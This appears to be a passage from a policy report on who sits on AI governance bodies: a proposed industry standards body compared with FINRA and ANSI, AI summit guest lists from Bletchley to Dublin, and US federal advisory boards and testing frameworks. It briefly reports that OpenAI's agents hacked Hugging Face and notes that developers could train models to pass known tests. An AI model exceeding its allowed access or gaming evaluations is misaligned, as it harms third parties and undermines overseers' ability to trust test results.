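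The closest precedent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, members had to develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", show a strong commitment to safety, and contribute to joint projects. The Forum defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this would exclude a company that had just caught up with the leaders.

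The founders were to set up the Forum's charter, governance and funding themselves. They also promised an advisory board and planned to consult civil society and governments about the design, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*. A university or a consumer group could therefore advise the Forum but not join it.

The Forum's founders did admit competitors. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, when Meta was the best-known American publisher of open-weight models. This is some evidence against the fear that founders will shut out rivals, although both newcomers were among the richest companies in the world. The Forum mainly shared research and good practice, so being left out could do a company only limited harm. Exclusion from drafting SAFA's standards would hurt a company much more if customers or governments came to rely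 on them.

### How FINRA divides its seats

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them and settles disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. US law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join.

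The body's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on the board. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and industry governors must have a current or recent connection to one.

The by-laws also reserve seven of the industry seats by firm size. Firms with up to 150 registered staff elect three governors, firms with 151 to 499 elect one, and firms with 500 or more elect three. The other three industry seats go to particular kinds of business, such as firms connected to investment funds. Only small firms vote for the three small-firm seats, so a large bank cannot use its size to win them. An AI body could copy this by letting developers with fewer than, say, 200 employees elect their own representatives.

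The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires only that members be fairly represented in the choice of directors, and that at least one director represent both investors and companies that issue securities and have no ties to a broker. The public majority comes from FINRA's own by-laws, which FINRA cannot change without SEC review.

FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC. For most significant changes, the SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative. People without a seat at FINRA, such as a pensioners' group it has ignored, can therefore take their objections to a public agency that has the power to stop the rule.

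| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for almost all brokerage firms | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Terms undecided |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source seats | Not announced |
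| Seats by size of firm | Seven of the ten industry seats | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced; presumably the founders |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market once tests become compulsory | Not set out |

SAFA copies FINRA's idea that an industry can write technical rules faster than a government and can certify the professionals who apply them. Unlike FINRA, it has no supervisor, and companies have no legal duty to join. It may or may not end up with a public majority.

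Without a supervisor, SAFA would also have less reason to keep writing rules. Thomas points out that an industry body under no pressure would serve its own interests best by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping. He proposes a supervisor that can request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. The AI companies may fear a future law enough to keep working on the rules, but that threat is much vaguer than a deadline.

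FINRA has plenty of critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerage firms over investors, and its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said that its fines are too low, according to Kahn. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it applied the label to none, while SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG's clients may benefit from a tougher FINRA, but the gap is hard to dismiss. FINRA had a public majority and a federal supervisor at the time. A body with neither would probably find it even harder to act against the companies that pay for it.

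### A one-third limit on a board of fifteen

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits organisations that write voluntary standards in the United States. Under the balance rule in its *Essential Requirements*, no single interest category should hold more than one third of the seats on a committee that votes on safety-related standards, or a majority on a committee that votes on other standards. Typical categories are producers, users and people with a general interest. These limits are not absolute, but a committee that exceeds them must try to recruit members from the missing categories.

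SAFA would have to follow ANSI's rules only if it wanted ANSI to recognise its work as American National Standards, and none of the reports mentions such a plan. The founders could still adopt the one-third limit.

Suppose SAFA has a 15-member board and a rule needs 10 votes to pass. The limit allows frontier developers five seats. Businesses that use AI hold four, independent specialists three and civil society groups two, and a union holds one. The board considers a rule that developers must report serious incidents to a public authority within three days. All five developers vote against it, but it passes because the other ten members vote for it.

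If a sixth developer took one of the business users' seats, the six developers could block the rule by voting together, because only nine of the 15 members would be left to support it and it needs ten votes. The one-third limit caps developers at five seats, one fewer than they would need to block a rule on their own.

To pass a rule that the five developers oppose, all ten other members must attend and vote for it. If the union's representative is ill, or a hospital withholds its vote because it worries that its AI supplier will raise prices, the rule gets nine votes, one short of the requirement. If the requirement were lowered to nine, the developers would need two allies or absences to block a rule instead of one.

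The limit also works against developers who want to pass something, since they must win over five other members.

FINRA's board would exceed ANSI's limit, because its 10 industry governors hold about 45 percent of the 22 seats that Thomas counts. Industry could block a rule that needed two thirds of those seats, or 15 votes, with two votes to spare, but the public governors could pass a rule on their own if it needed only a simple majority of 12. Judging SAFA's board will therefore require knowing both how many seats each group has and how many votes a decision takes.

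### Categories, independence, money and staff

The hypothetical board can satisfy the one-third limit and still favour the developers. Two of the four business users might be a cloud company that owns shares in a frontier developer and a chip maker that sells to all the frontier developers. Neither would count towards the five developer seats. But both may vote with the developers against a rule that would delay new models, and seven votes are more than enough to block it.

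The choice of independent members is just as important. A strict test such as FINRA's would probably prevent Christiano from taking an independent seat, because he sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Barnes has no such post, but organisations that test models often depend on developers for access to them. Neither fact suggests that either would act improperly, and SAFA reportedly had them in mind as scientific advisers, for whom a looser test may be enough. At the start, the founders will decide which test to apply.

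Thomas suggests that a new independent governor should need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The first independent governors can't be chosen this way, so he proposes either naming them in the law or having them selected by a committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. SAFA has no such law, but it could still use a selection committee.

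Members can also lose their independence after they join. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. For example, a professor might start advising a developer a few months after joining. The board could require members to declare new ties every few months and to give up their seats if they no longer qualify as independent.

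Funders can influence a board without changing who votes on it. Suppose the 15-member board votes 10 to 5 in favor of testing models that companies use only internally. A founder that pays a third of the budget then mentions that it will review its contribution next year. The ten members keep their seats and votes, but they will probably think about that remark before the next decision.

Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would use only non-industry money to write the standards, but let companies pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas accepts industry money but would collect it through a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withdraw its share. Both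 schemes are better than voluntary contributions from three founders, though a levy needs legislation and neutral donors may be hard to find.

Staff may matter more than the board because, in Thomas's design, technical employees write the rules and the governors only approve them. The union's representative on the board sees the text only when it is nearly finished. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, and he would borrow some from member companies to keep the organisation's knowledge current. An engineer on loan from a developer may be the best person to write a testing rule, but she also knows which wording would cause trouble for the colleagues she will soon rejoin.

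Even a well-staffed, well-funded body depends on access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. They would combine access and several years of funding in a single agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect money for assessing effects on rights such as privacy. Otherwise the body would measure only what companies and security agencies fear, while the public also worries about jobs and inequality. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) raises a related objection to the June paper. SAFA could reply that a body with a narrow task will do it better, and that other agencies deal with employment and privacy. That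 is a fair defence of keeping the list of tests short, but the founders would still choose which tests are on it.

To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues propose that outsiders help the companies and the government draft the design before the body exists. These outsiders would be a research institution with defence experience, a civil society group, specialists in measurement and benchmarks, and a neutral convener. The reports on SAFA's working group do not suggest that it includes such partners. Once the founders adopt a charter, anyone who joins later will need their agreement to change it.

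## International AI summits and their invitation lists

At an AI summit, government leaders, technology executives and a varying number of other guests meet for a day or more to discuss AI. Most summits produce a non-binding joint declaration. The main series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and then moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the series has no secretariat and no governing framework. Each host government therefore decides whom to admit, what to discuss and how anyone outside government can contribute. Ireland had the same freedom when it held its own summit in Dublin in October 2026.

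### Bletchley Park

The UK government invited other governments, large technology companies and a limited selection of civil society groups to its AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that nobody would represent workers or the communities most affected by AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns on how organisations use data, coordinated the letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose member unions represent 191 million people.

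The letter called the summit "a missed opportunity" and "a closed-door event". It also objected to the government's choice of subject, catastrophic risks from frontier models. The signatories were more worried about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, postcodes counting against loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

The choice of subject largely determined who was invited. A meeting about frontier risk needs developers because few other people know what the next frontier model might do. A summit on algorithmic dismissal could hardly have excluded unions, which know more about it than frontier developers do.

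Sunak defended the summit's subject in a speech on 26 October. He said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk from AI yet, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. He added that only the companies building the technology were testing its safety, so his government had put £100 million into a taskforce that could run its own tests. He wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on the nature of these risks.

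This is a reasonable argument for the summit's topic but a weaker one for its guest list. The summit produced a statement that both the United States and China accepted. But if developers were the only people testing their own models, the government had good reason to invite more independent specialists. A few union representatives would not have stopped the governments from discussing frontier risk, either.

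An invitation might not have given a guest much influence over the summit's declaration, though. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had agreed to, on the summit's opening day, The Irish Times reported in *Global AI safety summit publishes Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Diplomats must have settled most of the wording before the guests arrived, so a union leader who proposed a sentence on algorithmic dismissal that morning would have needed 28 governments to accept it within hours. Seeing a draft weeks earlier would have helped her more than attending.

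### Wider attendance in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 was much more open. The organisers held a public consultation, said they wanted the gathering to be "as inclusive as possible", and set up a steering committee and working groups with several kinds of member. But on 5 February, five days before the opening, civil society groups still did not know which of them would take part or what they could do there, according to Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025), an appeal that more than 40 experts had signed by that date.

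The appeal made three requests: an open process for selecting civil society participants, a duty to respond to their contributions, and funding so that poorer organisations could take part. The duty to respond would have made the consultation's effect easier to judge. If an organiser has to write "we rejected this proposal because three governments opposed it", the people who proposed it learn whom to persuade next time. Without a reply, they cannot tell whether anyone read it. Hickok and colleagues describe the influence of the Paris working groups as "variable" and note that access to the main summit was restricted.

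India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in a Global Majority country. The government set up working groups and published their results, accredited events run by other organisations, and let the general public attend. One side event drew more than 400 academics, officials, company representatives and civil society experts. But the organisers excluded civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues are not neutral, because they work for two organisations that ran this side event and want a larger role at summits. Still, their account of who could enter on which day is specific, and other participants could easily dispute it if it were wrong.

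The New Delhi Declaration had a very different subject from Bletchley's. The National (2026) lists wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, trusted AI, and AI for science among the declaration's seven pillars. The declaration also calls for "multistakeholder engagement". At first 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* later put the total at 91 countries and organisations. The text covers retraining for workers and AI's growing demand for energy, but everything in it is voluntary. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the declaration. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that others thought it too generic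 to protect the public.

Hickok and colleagues think that broader participation over several summits helped bring equity and sovereignty into the discussion. But India's government also wanted those themes and, as host, could put them on the agenda itself, so the declaration might have been much the same if no charity had come to New Delhi.

A better test is whether the declaration reflects something civil society wanted more than the governments did, such as human rights. Hickok and colleagues find that it falls short on human rights. It also has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments. On this evidence, civil society gained very little influence over the text by attending a summit, although India's government gained a lot by hosting one.

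### Who spoke in Dublin

The Irish government held its International AI Summit at the Royal Dublin Society on 14 October 2026, while Ireland chaired the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. According to the government's *International AI Summit* website, the slogan was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness" and delegates could attend by invitation only.

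*At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) counts the speakers on the summit's official agenda. Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication, published the analysis five days before the event.

| Speakers | Slots out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 (82%) |
| Irish ministers, including the Taoiseach (prime minister) | 4 |
| European commissioners | 3 |
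| Trade unions | 1 |
| Civil society organisations | 0 |
| Academics | 0 |

Companies and business groups had 37 of the 38 slots that did not go to politicians. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent places, and five of the six companies that had signed the White House Accord two weeks earlier were due on stage. A panel on AI in patient care consisted of three large pharmaceutical companies and Nuritas, an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides. It included no patients' group or health authority, although a hospital regulator could have explained what evidence it needs before doctors may rely on an AI system.

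Even the one union speaker was a late addition. Irish unions complained publicly in July that workers had no representative, not even on a planned panel about AI in the workplace. In September, members of the Irish parliament challenged the responsible minister about it at a committee hearing. The organisers then added a speaker from the Communications Workers' Union, who was to share a ten-minute slot with Technology Ireland, an employers' group.

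The 82 percent figure is easy to check against the agenda, but it doesn't measure the power of the largest technology companies. The 37 company slots also went to drug makers, smaller firms and European businesses such as Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson. Some of these companies buy AI from the largest developers and may want those developers to face stricter duties. A keynote also counts the same as a share of a ten-minute conversation, which probably makes the agenda look slightly more balanced than it was.

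Speaking at a summit does not give someone a role in drafting its declaration. An executive can give a keynote without seeing the text, half of which may be the work of an adviser who never goes on stage.

The government did not publish the guest list, which might have been more revealing. About 1,500 people were expected, including an undisclosed number of European officials. Ireland was chairing the last stage of negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the bloc's main privacy law. A lobbyist who wanted to change a clause in that package would have gained more from a short, informal conversation with the right official than from a place on a panel. Academics and charities may also have been among the guests, but without the list, outsiders cannot tell who had the chance to speak to officials.

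### The summit and the counter-summit

*Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) describes a summit that showcased technology such as robots and smart glasses and included a dance routine. Delegates had to pass protesters and a picket of striking public sector workers. Several attendees told Carolan they thought the event was mostly an exercise in national branding. A parliamentary question revealed that the government had set aside €341,000 for the summit from its Council presidency budget. Two other state agencies contributed sums that the government did not disclose.

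Although the agenda was full of companies, the speakers discussed AI's risks. A co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent incidents "early warning shots" of the technology's potential for harm, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust. But the programme included no independent specialist who could say whether the developers' precautions were good enough.

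The CWU's technology branch, the Digital and Techworker Alliance, had held a Workers' AI Counter Summit at the union's Dublin headquarters the previous weekend. The organisers invited workers, researchers and artists to contribute to the programme, with a deadline of 1 September. DATA Ireland's *AI Counter Summit* (2026) lists questions such as who decides how AI enters a workplace and what part collective bargaining should play, and says the aim was not a blanket rejection of technology. The speakers included the technology critic Paris Marx, a researcher from SOMO, which investigates multinational companies, and Abeba Birhane, whose study of regulatory capture appears earlier.

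Speakers at the counter-summit described employers who use AI to monitor staff while the staff see none of the benefits, as The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff* (2026) reported. Attendees also heard that some employers, including law firms, want to eliminate many entry-level roles. The government's own session on work had little time for this kind of evidence. The counter-summit was also one-sided, since its organisers wanted a space for critics and its tagline was "Workers Against Slopaganda". The two events gave everyone a chance to speak, but employers and unions had only ten minutes together to answer each other.

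### The Dublin Declaration

The government launched its Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence at the summit, so the text was finished before most of the speakers had spoken. Its signatories, which do not include Italy or Spain, promise to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep control of their data. Boran (2026), in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, complains that the declaration does not define sovereignty or specify whom Europe depends on.

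If the signatories kept their promise to reduce dependencies, Microsoft, Google and Amazon would lose some of their European business. All three companies had speakers in Dublin, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the morning's keynote shortly after the Irish minister who introduced him had signed the declaration. The promise suggests that speaking there did not let the companies dictate the text. However, they may not have minded it much, because it has no named supplier and no deadline.

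The excluded groups gained more from the pressure around the summit than from the declaration. Unions wanted a say in how employers introduce AI. On the day of the summit, the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace and urged critics to focus on the positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). The forum may help workers more than the ten-minute slot, if unions get seats and it starts work before employers have bought their systems. It is unclear whether the complaints prompted the forum or the government had already planned it.

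Before the 2025 Paris summit, civil society groups asked for open selection of participants and for organisers to respond to contributions. These requests again went largely unmet in Dublin. The Irish government chose its guests privately, and groups with no invitation and no draft to comment on had little to contribute to.

### Reasons to keep a meeting small

A minister is more likely to tell twenty people than a thousand that her country cannot test a frontier model. Small meetings also make it easier to agree on exact wording, and a host can invite only parties that can keep the promises under discussion. A meeting on how to shut down a dangerous model, for example, has to include the company that runs it.

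There is some evidence that smaller groups produce more specific texts. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that is more concrete than anything the 86 countries in New Delhi agreed to. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The developers promise to set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and the governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

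The comparison slightly favors the small meeting, because 86 governments may be unable to agree on a text that nine willing ones accept. Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris. Some of the promises also have exceptions that make them easier to avoid, such as supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate". But a company's staff could at least ask whether the promised shutdown mechanism exists.

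The Paris signatories also show that a short list need not be limited to the largest companies. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, they include smaller firms such as Cohere, Mistral, Synthesia and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. Sierra Leone also signed. No union, civil society group or research institution did, although the declaration describes "policy makers, researchers and developers" as committed to a common framework for evaluating models. It does not mention algorithmic dismissal, unfair profiling or biometric surveillance, which the Bletchley letter had raised three years earlier.

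Other hosts have included an independent speaker at very small meetings. When the EU's 27 national leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first summit on AI, the two outside speakers were Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who is known for his warnings about AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). A host can also have someone other than a company draft a meeting's principles. King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences, drafted the ten principles that came out of it (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

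The arguments for a small meeting do not apply to the October summit in Dublin. It had space for 1,500 people, which is too many for a frank discussion and enough to include a patients' group. The Irish government could reasonably answer that it was promoting investment and had never promised a balanced debate. Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40 percent of Ireland's corporate tax in 2025, so the government had a strong interest in pleasing such companies. An industry fair would do little harm, but this one also launched a declaration and brought executives together with officials while Ireland was negotiating changes to the law. If the organisers had given four of the company slots to a patients' group, a security researcher, a privacy organisation and a second union, companies and business groups would still have had 33 of the 45 slots, or 73 percent.

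Hickok and colleagues want summits to have "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society work through the same questions together instead of holding parallel events. Switzerland, which will host the next summit of the main series in Geneva in 2027, could try this in a few working sessions. It could also publish the guest list and a draft declaration a month in advance, so that people who weren't invited could send in objections while governments could still change the text.

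## Security specialists on US federal advisory bodies

A federal advisory body can offer an independent specialist more than a summit can, because its members meet repeatedly and may see drafts while officials can still change them. The Biden administration set up two such bodies for AI in 2024. The Department of Homeland Security, which deals with terrorism, cyberattacks and other domestic threats, founded the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a small group of mostly chief executives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had more than 200 members. The Trump administration closed the Board in March 2025, and NIST later dropped "safety" from the Consortium's name.

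### Who belonged to each body

Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs* lists the 22 people DHS appointed to the Board in April 2024. Thirteen ran companies, and ten of those were technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. The other three were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. The Board also included the heads of three rights groups, three public officials, a Stanford professor and a Brookings Institution researcher.

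The remaining member, Rumman Chowdhury, was the only independent specialist in testing AI. She ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. Some of the executives' companies employed excellent security staff, and Cisco and Microsoft sell security products, but those specialists worked for companies the Board's advice would affect.

The Consortium's first membership list, published in February 2024, contains 224 organisations, counting Humane Intelligence once although it appears twice (NIST, 2024). A few organisations are hard to classify, so the figures for the Consortium are approximate.

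| Kind of member | Board, April 2024 | Consortium, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 117 |
| Universities and their research centres | 1 | 38 |
| Public officials or agencies | 3 | 3 |
| Unions | 0 | 1 |
| Other non-profits, including trade associations | 5 | 65 |
| Total | 22 | 224 |
| Independent specialists included above | 1 | At least 16 |

The Consortium's specialists included METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI and Redwood Research, which study or test how advanced models behave. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific worked on biological threats. CrowdStrike investigates computer break-ins, and OWASP publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. BABL AI and ORCAA audit algorithms.

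Companies made up 59 percent of the Board and 52 percent of the larger Consortium, while specialists made up only about 5 and 7 percent. But the Consortium's sixteen specialist organisations can divide the work. One can check a biological test while another checks whether an attacker could steal the model. On the Board, Chowdhury could question Sam Altman in person, which METR probably could not do through the Consortium, but no one person can cover all those subjects.

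The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could have appointed more specialists without removing any executives. Its *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) allowed up to 35 members besides the Secretary. If DHS had filled the 13 empty seats with people from outside business, the company heads' share would have fallen from 59 to 37 percent.

### The fair balance requirement

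The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs most groups of outsiders who advise the US executive branch. It requires each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its viewpoints and in relation to the committee's work. The law applies when a committee has at least one member from outside the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that such a committee must also file a charter, give notice of its meetings and open them to the public.

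The Act does not set a quota. Each federal agency decides which points of view matter for a committee's task, and can plan the membership using *Preparing Membership Balance Plans*, guidance from GSA, which oversees the committees. Two agencies could therefore appoint very different committees on the same subject and both call them balanced. An excluded specialist may not get much help from a court. *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a law review note by Walters, examines the difficulty of enforcing a phrase as loose as "fair balance".

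The DHS Board was exempt from even this loose requirement. The Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary exempt a committee from FACA, and Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas exempted the Board because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". In the founding notice, DHS still promised a balanced membership, but it left itself to judge whether it had kept that promise.

Some secrecy was reasonable, because an electricity company won't describe the weaknesses in its network if an attacker can sit in the audience. However, FACA lets an agency close all or part of a meeting to protect classified and other sensitive information. DHS could have kept the fair balance requirement and closed the sessions that needed secrecy.

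Other bodies fall outside the Act because of how officials set them up. Members of the Consortium sign cooperative research agreements with NIST and contribute expertise, so it is formally a research partnership rather than an advisory committee. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is also outside the Act if all its members are federal officials. It can consult any number of companies without giving them seats. A private standards body with no federal role, such as the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has no such duty.

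DHS also chose a type of membership that suits lobbyists better than specialists. Everyone on the Board was a "representative", who speaks for a group and doesn't have to be impartial. The notice ruled out "special government employees", who are outside experts working part-time for the government. They give their own judgement and come under federal conflict-of-interest rules.

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, criticised a similar practice in 2004. It found that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives of their fields instead of in the category created for experts. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that this was inappropriate. Altman could represent OpenAI on the DHS Board, but it is less clear whom a tester should represent. A tester who represents the testing business is there to promote it, and the ethics rules for experts should apply to one appointed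 for her independent judgement.

### What the two bodies produced

In November 2024 DHS published a framework, developed with the Board, for using AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and telephone networks. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that the framework assigns voluntary responsibilities to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. Mayorkas said industry had been "intensely engaged" and had helped make the guidelines practical. All 23 people then on the Board supported the framework.

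This is good evidence that companies influenced the text, though not that they weakened it. A water company, for example, may well have pointed out that a proposed check would require shutting down its pumps. The evidence for the other members' influence is weaker. The framework says public bodies should not fund discriminatory technologies, which the three rights groups presumably welcomed. But the Biden administration also wanted to prevent discrimination by AI, so its officials could have written that sentence without prompting. No published account attributes any sentence to Chowdhury. An earlier draft with the members' comments might, but FACA does not require an exempt committee to release one.

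The Board had little time to follow up. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting secretary dismissed the members of every Department of Homeland Security (DHS) advisory committee, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. DHS then abolished the Board itself, effective 7 March, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). Members served "at the pleasure of the Secretary", so neither the specialists nor the chief executives had any protection from dismissal.

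The same dismissals removed a group with much more security expertise, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It brought together public and private experts to investigate major cyberattacks and recommend changes. When its members lost their posts, they were investigating how hackers linked to China had got into at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The administration said it was eliminating the misuse of resources, but it did not accuse this board of misusing any in the memo that The Record quotes.

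The Consortium lasted longer. It grew to more than 280 organisations, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and was supposed to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. In December 2024 its members met in person for the first time to review their progress and set priorities for the next year (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*). The Consortium was ten months old by then, so any influence its members had must have come in large part through smaller groups and contact with NIST's staff.

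NIST wrote its own guidelines, and it is hard to trace any one of them to a Consortium member. Two years after founding the body, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, directed it towards innovation and adoption, and invited new members. Its six task groups work on measurement and evaluation, which METR and similar organisations know well. These organisations can still contribute, but NIST decides what they work on, and evaluation can also mean testing whether a model helps an office work faster.

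The specialists had a right to advise in both bodies but no documented drafting power. The Consortium was better for them because it had room for several kinds of expertise and outlasted a change of government. On the DHS Board, one specialist served with 13 company heads for nine months, and the voluntary document they produced lost its sponsors two months after publication.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

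The federal government also employs its own AI specialists. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Consortium was created to support, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It tests the safety and capabilities of advanced models, and developers cooperate voluntarily.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, describes a struggling organisation that receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The Center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

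Two former officials told the Associated Press that the Center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior Center officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

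The move could help the testers, because an official who works beside the president's advisers can warn them about a dangerous model the day she finds the problem and may get funding more easily. It also makes the testers easier to pressure. An adviser who has promised a company a quick release can now ask the person who supervises the tests to soften a finding. No evidence has emerged that this has happened, but outside researchers could look for signs of it when the Center published its reports.

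### The framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that often challenges the Trump administration, describes the terms. The government first decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before release. "Trusted partners" also receive the model before the public does.

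Developers had reason to take part in this voluntary scheme. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend two models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new models to partners that officials had vetted.

Officials finished the framework around the end of July, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy had asked for the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents, and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's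 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. The framework is seven pages. Another seven are a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The remaining 46 are messages that told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

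The letter cites national security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice as reasons for withholding the seven pages in full. Some of these reasons are plausible, since a developer that knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them, and hackers might target a partner that has an unreleased model. But a sentence explaining how a security laboratory can apply to become a partner would not help a hacker. Protect Democracy adds that the executive order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered, not the framework itself.

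In the letter, the government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. If that is the usual route to early access, a developer's customers have a better chance of getting it than a non-profit that wants to test the model but has never bought anything. But some customers may be security companies, and a single line in a legal letter is weak evidence.

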